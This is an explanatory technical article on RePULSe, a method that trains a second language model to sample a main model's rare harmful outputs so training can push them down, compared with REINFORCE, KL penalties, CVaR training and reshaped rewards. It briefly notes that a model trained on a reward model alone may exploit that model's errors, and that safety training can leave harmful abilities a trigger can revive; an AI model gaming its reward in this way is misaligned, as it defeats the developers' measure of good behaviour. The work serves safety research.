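# Training a Separate Sampler to Find and Suppress a Language Model's Rare Harmful Outputs

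## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning leave rare harmful outputs in place?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The probability of a whole output y after a prompt x is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

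p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The softmax never returns exactly zero, so in principle every string of tokens keeps some probability, including harmful ones. The probability of a long sequence can be "astronomically small", as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, but a chatbot samples its replies at random from this distribution. It can therefore refuse a question thousands of times and still answer it once with a recipe for poison.

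Pretraining on large amounts of text gives the model its initial distribution. Developers then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs in pairs, and developers fit a reward model r that gives higher scores to the outputs people preferred. They then fine-tune the language model meant for use, here called the main model, to raise its average score:

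J = average of r(x, y), over training prompts x and outputs y drawn from p(· | x)

A rare output affects the average reward only in proportion to its probability. If an output has probability one in a million and a reward ten points below all the others, it lowers the average by a hundred-thousandth of a point.

The simplest algorithm in wide use for raising J is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. The computer samples a batch of outputs, scores them, and moves the model's parameters in the direction

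(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

averaged over the batch. Here ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of y, and b, the baseline, is a typical score. Outputs that score above the baseline become more probable and outputs below it less so. The baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and reduces its noise. In the leave-one-out form, RLOO, the computer samples several outputs for each prompt, and the baseline for each output is the mean reward of the others. Suppose four outputs to one prompt score 3, 3, 3 and −5. The bad one has a baseline of 3 and so a weight of −8, while each good one has a baseline of 1/3 and a weight of about +2.7. If all four had scored 3, every weight would have been zero. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, describes the same effect in a close relative of RLOO: prompts on which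 all sampled outputs earn equal reward produce no update at all.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained on its score alone may exploit its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The text can also degenerate or lose its variety. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, and the result is called the return. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the main model and p₀, the model before reinforcement learning. This divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the main model's own outputs. The penalty keeps the main model near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

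### How often a bad output turns up in training

REINFORCE directly lowers an output's probability only when that output appears in the batch. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, base their method on this observation. The probability of an output that isn't sampled can fall only indirectly, either because other outputs gain probability and the total must stay at one, or because the model learns to avoid a similar output and this generalizes.

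Suppose one in 10,000 of the main model's outputs is bad, meaning it fails some stated test, usually because its reward is below a fixed threshold. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used batches of 250 outputs, five for each of 50 prompts. Such a batch has about a 97.5% chance (0.9999²⁵⁰) of containing no bad output, so about 39 out of 40 updates don't directly train the model against bad outputs. A full pass through their 20,000 training prompts produces 100,000 outputs, about ten of them bad. At a failure rate of one in a million, we would expect one bad output in ten passes, and their ordinary reinforcement learning runs lasted only four passes.

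The few bad outputs that turn up receive a strong push, like the −8 above. A larger batch would make the updates less erratic but would not increase the average push.

### Why more samples would not help

The cleanest way to see this is to imagine a model with a separate, freely adjustable logit θ for every complete output to a single prompt. Raising the logit of y slightly increases log p(y) at the rate 1 − p(y) and decreases the log-probability of every other output at the rate p(y). Put these rates into the REINFORCE formula, average over all outputs exactly as if the batch were infinite, and the baseline cancels. What remains is

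change in θ(y) = η · p(y) · (r(y) − J)

where η is the learning rate. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, build their analysis on this formula. For a bad output the factor r(y) − J stays large and negative throughout training. The factor p(y) shrinks as training succeeds, and the push on the logit shrinks with it.

With only two outputs the decline is easy to calculate. Let the bad one have probability ε and let its reward be lower by Δ. At each step its logit falls by about ηΔε and the good output's logit rises by the same amount, so ε shrinks by a fraction of about 2ηΔε. That is the same as saying that 1/ε grows by a constant 2ηΔ per step:

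ε(t) ≈ 1 / (1/ε₀ + 2ηΔt)

Over a long run, the probability of the bad output falls as 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. With Δ = 1 and η = 2/5, the learning rate in the proofs of Mei and colleagues, reducing that probability from 10% to 1% takes about 120 steps. The next tenfold reduction takes about 1,100 steps, and the one after that about 11,000. Going from one in 10,000 to one in a million takes another 1.2 million steps. All of these counts assume perfect gradients.

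Published convergence rates are consistent with this. Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, the shortfall between the average reward and the best possible reward is at most a constant divided by t. They also proved that this rate cannot be improved, because for large t and learning rates up to 1, the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ here is the gap between the best and second-best outputs. Since their rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall cannot exceed the combined probability of all outputs short of the best, so that probability cannot fall faster than 1/t either. This bound covers mediocre and harmful outputs together. For single outputs, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) gives an equation for a continuous-time version of the algorithm with noise. In it, the average rate at which the best output's logit pulls away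 from a worse output's logit has two parts. One is the worse output's probability times its reward gap. The other is proportional to the remaining average shortfall and is the indirect effect of probabilities summing to one. Both go to zero as the model improves.

The most serious gap in this argument is that a real language model doesn't have a separate, freely adjustable logit for each output. Its outputs share parameters, so training on one can affect others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies an intermediate case in which each output has a fixed list of features and the model learns one weight per feature. There, the change in an output's logit is its own term, still scaled by its own probability, plus a contribution from every other output, weighted by how similar their features are. Lowering the logit of a common insult therefore also lowers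 the logit of a rarer insult that resembles it. But training may raise the logit of a rare harmful output, such as clear and courteous instructions for something terrible, if it shares features with well-rewarded text.

Shang and colleagues also compared two reward functions that differ only on outputs the model was unlikely to produce at the start. They proved that if those outputs were improbable enough, a given amount of training on either function gives nearly the same model. A reward model that scored a rare atrocity as excellent would therefore produce much the same model as one that scored it correctly. The theorem requires the outputs to be exponentially less probable the longer training runs, and it shows only that the two models' overall output distributions are close, so the probability of one rare output could still differ many times over. It does establish that the softmax itself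 reduces the influence of improbable outputs, so scarce samples are not the only problem.

Adam, the usual optimiser, does not make up for a prompt's small gradient, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and the prompt still contributes little compared with the others. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that a prompt's expected gradient vanishes when the rewards of the model's outputs to it hardly vary, and extended the result to PPO, a more elaborate algorithm in the same family. In their experiments, which used Adam, reinforcement learning had limited effect on such prompts, and raising the learning rate, changing the temperature or adding a bonus for randomness did not adequately fix the problem. The paper focuses on prompts that a model answers uniformly badly, but rewards also hardly vary on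 a prompt that it answers well 999,999 times in a million.

Reinforcement learning can also be slow to recover good outputs that have become rare. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem on which the starting model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. REINFORCE with exact gradients first drives that probability exponentially low, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover the response. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this. In both cases, the gradient weights each output by its current probability, so the algorithm is slow to change the probability of outputs the model rarely produces.

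### The floor under the KL penalty

So far the probability of a bad output falls slowly but has no lower limit. The KL penalty supplies one. With the penalty in place, the reward r(y) in the logit update gives way to

r(y) + λ log(p₀(y) / p(y))

As p(y) drops below p₀(y), the logarithm grows and offsets more and more of the low reward, until the push stops altogether. The balance lies at the distribution with the highest possible return, for which *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) and Zhao and colleagues both give the formula:

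p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every output with nonzero probability under the starting model also has nonzero probability under p\*. Training longer cannot remove that probability, because p\* is the distribution that training approaches.

How much this floor matters depends on λ. Zhao and colleagues used λ = 0.2 with one small model and λ = 2 with another. If two outputs' rewards differ by ten points, then at λ = 0.2 the optimum multiplies the odds of the worse one by e⁻⁵⁰, about 2 in 10²². The floor is then negligible in practice, and the only problem is that training approaches it slowly. At λ = 2 the factor is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. If the starting model produced each output once in 1,000 tries, the worse one would settle at odds of about 1 to 150 relative to the better one, and could still appear in ordinary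 use. Any model that produces bad outputs less often than p\* does must also have a lower return, because p\* has the highest return available.

In theory, penalties of this kind speed up convergence. Mei and colleagues showed that a bonus for randomness, equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, replaces the 1/t convergence rate with an exponential one. But bad outputs still have a positive probability in the distribution that training converges to, and the rate in the proof depends on the smallest probability that any output has during training. When some outputs have a probability of one in a million or less, the guaranteed rate may be too slow to be useful.

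### What one failure in a million amounts to

A leftover probability of this size would be harmless if people used a model a few thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If query i has probability pᵢ of drawing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output among n queries is

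1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A million queries have a 63% chance of producing it, and a billion would produce it about 1,000 times. In practice, the probability varies between queries. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small but non-zero probability of producing a harmful reply, including attempted jailbreaks that the model refuses on most tries, and that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

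The model probably also keeps its ability to write harmful text after training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training makes such text less likely without removing that ability, so a suitable trigger can bring the text back.

Zhao and colleagues respond by using a second language model, the sampler, to search for failures. In their method, called RePULSe, the sampler learns to produce the low-reward outputs that the main model has almost stopped producing. A separate term in the training loss then lowers the main model's probability of those outputs, at a rate that does not fade as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning.

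## What objective does the combined training optimise?

In RePULSe, the sampler q learns to imitate a target distribution σ, which is the output distribution of the main model p reweighted towards low reward:

σ(y | x) = p(y | x) · φ(x, y) / Zσ(x)

The weight φ depends only on the reward. Zσ(x) is the sum of p(y | x) · φ(x, y) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhao and colleagues consider two choices of φ. In the threshold target, φ is 1 for outputs whose reward is below a fixed threshold and 0 for all others, so σ is the main model's distribution with every acceptable output removed. In the exponential target, φ is exp(−β r(x, y)), and the tilt strength β sets how much σ favours low-reward outputs. Their main experiments use the exponential target.

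### One training step

For each prompt in the batch, a training step runs as follows.

1. The sampler generates several outputs, and the reward model scores them.
2. The computer updates the sampler to bring it closer to σ. On average, this update raises the sampler's log-probability of outputs drawn from σ. It reduces a divergence that is large wherever σ has probability and the sampler has little, which discourages the sampler from settling on one kind of bad output and missing the rest.
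3. Each of the same outputs receives an importance weight, p(y | x) · φ(x, y) / q(y | x), which corrects for the difference between the sampler and σ. The computer then divides the weights by their sum. Zσ cancels in that division, so nobody needs to know it.
4. The main model generates its own outputs to the prompt, and the reward model scores those too.
5. The computer moves the main model's parameters in the direction

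E_p[(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)] − α · E_σ[∇ log p(y | x)]

E_p is an average over the main model's outputs, and E_σ is an average over σ, approximated using the sampler's weighted outputs. The first term is ordinary REINFORCE, usually with the KL penalty included in the reward. The second term lowers the log-probability of outputs from σ.

The push-down weight α sets how much the second term counts, and α = 0 reduces the method to ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.003 to 1 and usually got the best results between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced average return too much, and lower ones did little to suppress bad outputs. In a small test they also changed α during the run, and the finished model depended almost entirely on the last value, as one would expect if training settles near the optimum of some fixed objective.

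### The objective behind the gradient

A short calculation shows what that objective is. Differentiate the logarithm of Zσ with respect to the main model's parameters. The reward model stays fixed, so only p changes, and ∇p equals p · ∇ log p:

∇ log Zσ = Σ φ · ∇p / Zσ = Σ (p · φ / Zσ) · ∇ log p = E_σ[∇ log p]

The result is exactly the average that RePULSe subtracts. Given exact samples from σ, the method therefore climbs the gradient of

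J − α · log Zσ(x), averaged over prompts

where J is the average reward, or the average return if there is a KL penalty.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives the same derivation for correct answers. It shows that training only on a model's correct answers raises the logarithm of the model's total probability of being correct. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this as a theorem. RePULSe uses the identity with the sign reversed. The identity holds only because σ reweights the current main model. A target built from the starting model p₀ would keep training against outputs that the main model had already stopped producing, and Zhao and colleagues found in limited tests that such targets performed worse.

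With the threshold target, Zσ is the total probability of bad outputs, so RePULSe lowers the logarithm of that probability. With the exponential target it lowers log E_p[exp(−βr)]. Up to a constant factor and a change of sign, this is the entropic risk measure, which Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, define as

−(1/β) · log E_p[exp(−βr)]

and use to train robots that avoid occasional disasters. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, trace the exponential utility behind it to Howard and Matheson's work of 1972. In these terms, RePULSe maximises the average reward plus αβ times the risk measure. At α = 0.1 and β = 10, the two count equally.

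Zhao and colleagues generally got their best results with β between 5 and 30, though they used smaller values with a reward model whose scores had a wider range. With β between 5 and 30, the measure lies close to the worst reward. For example, if the worst output has probability one in a million and β is 5, the measure is at most 2.8 points above that output's reward, however good all the other outputs are. Textbooks often explain the measure as roughly the average reward minus β/2 times the variance, but that approximation is for small β and is a poor guide to RePULSe.

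For example, a prompt might have three possible replies: a good one that scores 4, a dull one that scores 2 and a harmful one that scores −8. The main model gives the dull reply with probability 0.1, the harmful one with a tiny probability ε, and the good one otherwise. Reducing ε from 0.00001 to 0.000001 raises the average reward by about 0.0001. With α = 0.1, the same change improves the added term by 0.23 under the threshold target and by about 0.06 under the exponential target with β = 1. The added term improves more because it contains a logarithm, which depends on the ratio of new to old values, whereas average reward depends on the absolute change in probability.

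The logarithm applies to each prompt separately. Under the threshold target, halving a failure rate of one in ten therefore improves the objective as much as halving a failure rate of one in a million, although the first change prevents 100,000 times as many failures per query. A developer who wants the fewest harmful replies in total might not choose this weighting. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain probability, and point out that for a single prompt, maximising either leads to the same optimum. But their argument concerns success probability on its own. RePULSe combines the logarithm with the reward, so the logarithm also changes how much reward the training will give up for safety. It also changes the speed of training, which is the main reason to use it here.

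### Why the samples matter

All of this assumes exact samples from σ. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* works out what happens when the samples come from the model itself. If a computer draws N outputs, averages ∇ log p over the ones in the chosen set and skips the prompt when there are none, it follows the gradient of a truncated logarithm. In place of the factor 1/P that the true logarithm puts on the gradient of the set's probability P, the truncated version has

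(1 − (1 − P)ᴺ) / P

When P is one in a million and N is 5, the true factor is a million and the truncated one is about 5. For bad outputs, the objective is then no better than a fixed penalty for each failure, and the benefit of the logarithm is lost. If the sampler instead produces the bad output in 30% of its draws, at least one of five draws will contain it 83% of the time, and the main model gets about 83% of the full push.

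Training the risk measure from the main model's own outputs has a similar difficulty. The gradient that Nass and colleagues derive gives each sample a weight that grows exponentially as its reward falls. In the three-reply example with ε = 0.00001, the harmful reply would appear once in 100,000 samples and then carry about 50,000 times the weight of an ordinary sample. Granados and Pacheco describe such estimates as high-variance and numerically unstable. With the sampler, harmful replies appear often and carry moderate weights, provided that the sampler stays close to σ.

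A small sample from an imperfect sampler still gives a biased estimate. Because the weights are rescaled to sum to one, five harmless outputs are pushed down with the same total weight as five atrocious ones. With exact samples, these errors would average out across draws, but if the sampler stopped producing the harmful outputs, training would steadily make ordinary text less likely.

### How fast the probability falls

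The gain in speed is easiest to see in the simplified model with one free logit θ for every complete output. There the added term changes each logit by

−ηα · (σ(y) − p(y))

where η is again the learning rate. An output loses ground if its share of σ is larger than its probability under the main model, and gains ground otherwise.

Take the threshold target and a single bad output. Its share of σ is always 1, however rare it has become, so its logit falls by nearly ηα at every step. If there is also just one good output, that output's logit rises by the same amount, and the probability of the bad one falls exponentially:

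ε(t) ≈ ε₀ · exp(−2ηαt)

With η = 2/5 and α = 0.1, every tenfold reduction in probability takes about 29 steps. Going from one in 10,000 to one in a million therefore takes about 58 steps, compared with 1.2 million under average reward, where the probability declines as 1/t. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper on making models forget selected training data, describes the same behaviour as a danger. In a simple classifier, each step of this kind of update can move the model's output by a constant amount, so the model can drift away linearly in the number of steps, and a linear fall in log-probability is an exponential fall in probability.

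When there are several bad outputs, the downward push on their logits is divided among them. If a thousand are equally likely, each logit falls a thousand times more slowly than a single bad output's would, though still at a steady rate. In a real language model, this slowdown is partly offset because making one harmful output less likely also tends to make similar ones less likely.

Under the exponential target the harmful output's share does not stay at 1. In the three-reply example with β = 1, the shares of σ are:

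| Probability of the harmful reply | Harmful | Dull | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.000001 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

When the harmful reply's probability is one in 10,000, almost the whole push falls on that reply. By one in a million, the dull reply has 41% of σ but only 10% of the main model's probability, so most of the push falls on the dull reply. From there, each tenfold drop in the harmful reply's probability cuts its share of σ, and the push on it, by a factor of nearly ten. The slow 1/t decline then returns, but with a much better constant. At one in ten million and α = 0.1, the added term still moves the harmful reply's logit about 800 times as fast as the reward term does.

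The tilt strength β therefore sets how rare an output can become before the pressure fades. For an output whose reward is Δ below the others', the share stays large as long as β is at least roughly log(1/ε)/Δ. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same expression for the opposite task, finding rare good answers. In that setting, p is the total probability of the best outputs, and Δ is how far their reward exceeds that of the rest. Once β reaches log(1/p)/Δ, training lowers the probability of every inferior output.

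Doubling β in the example from 1 to 2 moves the halfway point from one in 100,000 to about one in four billion. With β = 5 and a gap of ten points, it would be around 2 in 10²². At the values Zhao and colleagues preferred, the formula therefore hardly limits how far the probability of a terrible output can fall, and the practical limit is whether the sampler can still find it. A large β also has a drawback. At β = 5, an output that scores one point lower than another counts about 150 times as much, so training concentrates on the very worst outputs and reaches the merely bad ones later.

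The threshold target avoids both effects, but it would treat a crude joke just below the threshold and a bomb recipe far below it as equally bad. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) train models to produce rare high-reward outputs. They object that a single threshold treats all rewards on the same side of it as equivalent, so a model can do well at that threshold and poorly at others. Their objective averages the log-probability of success over all thresholds. In limited tests, Zhao and colleagues found that the threshold target performed worse than the exponential one. They suspect this is because the sampler learns nothing if none of its outputs falls below the threshold, whereas the exponential target always directs it towards lower reward.

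### Gradient ascent or unlikelihood

RePULSe makes an output less likely by reversing the usual training gradient on it. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it increases the loss that ordinary training decreases. An earlier version that used REINFORCE for this step failed. The best-known alternative is the unlikelihood loss from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), which adds −log(1 − pₜ) for each token of the bad output, where pₜ is the token's probability given the text before it.

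The unlikelihood gradient differs from the gradient-ascent gradient only by a factor of pₜ/(1 − pₜ) at each token. This factor is 9 for a token with probability 0.9, 1 at probability 0.5 and about 0.001 at probability 0.001. Gradient ascent pushes down the token's own logit with strength 1 − pₜ, while unlikelihood does so with strength pₜ. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) derives the same result. Unlikelihood therefore pushes only weakly on low-probability tokens, which is the weakness RePULSe is meant to remove. Zhao and colleagues chose gradient ascent for this reason. They expect unlikelihood to be faster at the start of training but probably worse at reducing bad outputs that are already improbable, and they leave the experimental comparison to future work.

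Their reason is strongest when a harmful output depends on one or two unlikely tokens, such as an opening "Sure" where the model nearly always refuses. It is weaker for long outputs, because a text can be improbable without containing any improbable tokens. Twenty tokens with probability 0.5 each make a sequence with a probability of about one in a million, and unlikelihood would push on each token exactly as hard as gradient ascent does.

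The choice also gives up an advantage of unlikelihood, whose loss cannot go below zero. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) notes that log p(y), by contrast, can fall without limit and so outweigh the rest of the training objective. Neither loss specifies which outputs should receive the probability taken from the bad ones. The paper tested both on two datasets, with ordinary training on the acceptable tokens. Gradient ascent on the bad tokens made repeated words 17 and 38 times as frequent, while unlikelihood put stray question marks into 1.1% and 5.4% of outputs.

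### Why the KL penalty forces a trade-off

Without a KL penalty, a model that always gave the highest-scoring reply would have the highest possible average reward and no bad outputs, so safety need not reduce reward. With the penalty, p\* is the distribution with the highest possible return, and any model that produces bad outputs less often than p\* has a lower return. This trade-off applies near the optimum. A half-trained model can still increase its return while producing fewer bad outputs.

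The size of the unavoidable loss follows from another identity in the paper by Zhao and colleagues: a model's average return equals a constant minus λ times the KL divergence of the model from p\*. The cheapest way to eliminate bad outputs is therefore to move to the distribution closest to p\* that contains none. Zhang and colleagues give the solution to this kind of problem, which is to delete the bad outputs and scale up all the others by the same factor. If p\* produces bad outputs with probability ε\* on some prompt, the loss of return on that prompt is

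−λ · log(1 − ε\*)

For λ = 2 and ε\* = 0.1%, this comes to 0.002 points. On a prompt where p\* fails half the time, it is about 1.4 points. Where failures are rare, the KL penalty therefore requires only a very small sacrifice, and any larger one comes from the training procedure. Updates against bad outputs also change the probabilities of good ones through shared parameters. Even with a free logit for every output, the threshold update raises each good output's logit in proportion to its probability, which favours outputs that were already common instead of scaling up all good outputs by the same factor.

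The added term also changes the floor that the penalty puts under the probability of bad outputs. With the threshold target, the term contributes −α times the logarithm of that probability. This grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, while the loss of return need not exceed the amount above, so the combined objective sets no floor. With the exponential target, log Zσ cannot fall below −β times the highest reward, so the gain is limited. The optimum then keeps some probability on every output the starting model could produce, but far less on the worst ones than p\* does.

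## How does this differ from risk-averse training, reshaped rewards and searches for harmful prompts?

RePULSe changes the training objective and also trains a second model to find the outputs that the new objective penalises. Risk-averse training and reshaped rewards usually change only the objective. Attacker-defender training searches for harmful prompts rather than outputs. Some other methods obtain bad outputs without training a second model.

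### Training on the worst outputs

Risk-averse training usually optimises conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average return over a stated worst fraction of outputs. For a worst fraction f,

CVaR_f = average of R, over outputs with R ≤ q_f

where R is an output's return and q_f is the cut-off that a fraction f of outputs fall at or below. At f = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as f shrinks it approaches the worst return. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, give the gradient estimate that most CVaR methods start from. It is REINFORCE with three changes: the computer ignores every output above the cut-off, uses q_f as the baseline, and divides by f. No remaining output has a positive weight, so training only pushes outputs down, and the rest gain because probabilities sum to one.

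Zhao and colleagues first tried to suppress bad outputs with REINFORCE on samples from the target distribution, with the samples' average reward as the baseline. If four samples score −8, −8, −8 and −4, the average is −7, and the output that scored −4 gets a positive weight. The main model soon learned to write text that was bad but not the worst. A baseline above all the sampled rewards avoids this. They showed that raising the baseline amounts to adding gradient ascent on the bad samples, so they used gradient ascent alone.

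CVaR over the worst fraction f of replies gives rare failures more influence than average reward does, but only by a factor of about 1/f. In the earlier three-reply example, reducing the harmful reply's probability from 0.00001 to 0.000001 improved the average reward by about 0.0001 and RePULSe's added term by 0.23 under the threshold target. The same reduction raises the CVaR of the worst 10% by only about 0.0009, because the dull replies, which have a probability of 0.1, still make up nearly all of that 10%.

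In the simplified model with a free logit for every output, CVaR training lowers a bad output's logit at a rate proportional to that output's probability, so the probability still falls as 1/t, though roughly 1/f times as fast. To give real weight to a failure that happens once in a million outputs, a developer would need to set f near one in a million.

That choice would waste almost every sample. With f = 1%, training uses only one of every 100 outputs generated and scored. A batch of 250 outputs cannot represent a tail smaller than 0.4%, because 0.4% of the batch is a single output. Zhao and colleagues regard this inefficiency as the central problem of CVaR methods. They also point out that the worst fraction is a special case of their threshold target, in which the threshold moves to stay at a given percentile. A trained sampler could therefore supply the outputs that CVaR training needs.

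### What CVaR training has achieved with language models

Chaudhary and colleagues' method is called risk-averse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RA-RLHF). It has the model write a continuation for each prompt in a batch, then updates the model only on the continuations with the lowest returns. Training only on failures from the start would give the model too few examples of success, so they begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive text. They use the full batch for the first iterations, then reduce the share of continuations used at a constant rate until it reaches a final value, f.

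One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, GPT-2 averaged a sentiment score of −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after RA-RLHF. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 for ordinary training and 0.51 for RA-RLHF, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gains were clearer on the hardest prompts of two toxicity datasets, where scores rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83 (higher means less toxic), and no standard deviation exceeded 0.08. In a single run with the larger GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the film-review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11. RA-RLHF made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

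These results concern difficult prompts more than rare outputs. A batch mixes many prompts, so the lowest returns tend to come from hostile openings, and the reported scores are averages over such openings. Chaudhary and colleagues used values of f from 0.2 to 0.4 when they compared settings on the film reviews. A model could do very well on this test and still produce something terrible once in 100,000 replies to a friendly question.

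Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define the tail separately for each prompt, which is closer to the problem of rare outputs. They train one model that takes f as an input, so that a user can choose the degree of caution after training. In place of sorting a batch, they use an equivalent formula:

CVaR_f = maximum over η of: η − (1/f) · E_p[max(η − R, 0)]

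The best η is the cut-off q_f. A small network learns to predict q_f for each prompt and each f, while the language model learns to increase the value of the whole expression. Another small network turns f into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the language model's attention layers. For a model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

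They trained at values of f from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at values in between. The table shows their harmlessness scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where higher is safer. The models with a fixed f come from RA-RLHF.

| Training | Average over the worst 20% of replies | Average over the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| Fixed, f = 0.9 | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Fixed, f = 0.5 | 5.86 | 9.21 |
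| Fixed, f = 0.1 | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Adjustable f | 8.68 | 9.44 |

Training on the worst tenth improved results on the worst fifth by nearly three points compared with training on the worst nine tenths, without worsening the broader average. Results on film reviews looked less favourable. With the 70-million-parameter model, the average over the worst 80% fell from 0.89 to 0.79 when f dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, though the standard deviations across runs were about 0.25.

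The test drew 64 replies per prompt, so the worst 20% meant 13 replies. A failure with probability one in 10,000 would appear among 64 replies only 0.6% of the time. Liu, Wu and colleagues also bound the average squared error of their gradient estimates, and the bound grows with the square of 1/f. Lowering f from 0.1 to one in a million would make the bound 10 billion times as large. Actual errors may be far below the bound, but the formula does not solve the shortage of samples. The researchers note that users of CVaR in the energy industry often choose f between 0.01 and 0.1, far above one in a million.

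### Finding bad cases with the cross-entropy method

The closest predecessor of RePULSe's sampler comes from research on simulated environments. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) presents CeSoR, an algorithm that gradually reduces f and actively samples dangerous situations. Chaudhary and colleagues later adapted the gradual reduction of f. CeSoR applies to simulators whose conditions the developer can set, such as how icy the road is in a driving simulator.

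CeSoR draws these conditions from an adjustable distribution. After each batch, the cross-entropy method fits that distribution to the conditions that led to the lowest returns, so the next batch contains more of them. Part of every batch still comes from the original distribution, and importance weights correct for the changed sampling in the rest. CeSoR therefore gets many low-return episodes without discarding most of what it generates.

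This works when a few numbers control how dangerous a situation is and the fitting step is simple. Zhao and colleagues observe that the method was limited to settings where the best distribution has an exact formula or a developer can freely adjust such conditions. A chatbot answering a fixed prompt has no condition like road ice to adjust. Whether its reply is harmful depends on a long series of random token choices, each of which affects the next. RePULSe therefore uses a whole language model as the adjustable distribution and trains it by gradient descent.

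Other researchers have trained samplers for rare events to estimate ordinary average reward with less noise. This solves only part of the problem, because the 1/t decline occurs even with perfect gradients. The sampler also needs an objective that continues to suppress harmful outputs strongly once they are rare.

### Reshaping the reward

Another option is to leave the sampling alone and make bad outputs cost more. RePULSe has an exact connection with this approach, which Zhao and colleagues derive by supposing that the main model serves as its own sampler. The computer then draws outputs from p, and the importance weight of each output is

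σ(y | x) / p(y | x) = φ(x, y) / Zσ(x)

The push-down term thus becomes an average over the main model's own outputs, and it combines with the ordinary reward term into

E_p[(r(x, y) − α · φ(x, y)/Zσ(x) − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)]

This is REINFORCE with a penalty of αφ/Zσ subtracted from the reward. The penalty depends on the prompt through Zσ and is treated as a constant within each step.

With the threshold target, Zσ is the probability P of a bad output, so each bad output incurs a penalty of α/P points. At α = 0.1, the penalty is one point on a prompt that fails one time in ten and 100,000 points on a prompt that fails one time in a million. Because the penalty is inversely proportional to the failure rate, the training pressure against bad outputs does not weaken as they become rarer.

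A trained sampler and a reshaped reward give the same update on average, but they behave very differently in the small batches of a real training run. When the main model is its own sampler, the importance weight is 1/P for a bad output and zero for any other. The weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/P − 1, which is nearly a million when P is one in a million. When the sampler matches σ exactly, every weight is 1 and the variance is zero.

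A batch of 250 outputs from the main model has a 99.975% chance of containing no such failure, in which case the penalty has no effect. If a failure does occur, the update would be enormous. A developer would probably have to limit its size to keep training stable, which would also remove most of the penalty's intended effect.

Zσ is also unknown. Estimating it from five of the main model's own outputs reduces the factor of a million to at most five, much as in the truncated logarithm described earlier. Zhao and colleagues tested this version as a baseline, and the trained sampler gave a better trade-off in their experiments.

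They also tested a simpler baseline that drops Zσ and replaces the reward with

r(x, y) − α · exp(−β r(x, y))

With α and β both equal to 1, the penalty is 0.02 points for a reply that scores 4 and about 2,980 points for one that scores −8. In the free-logit model, the harmful reply's probability would initially fall about 250 times as fast as under the plain reward. But the push is still proportional to that probability, so the probability still declines as 1/t.

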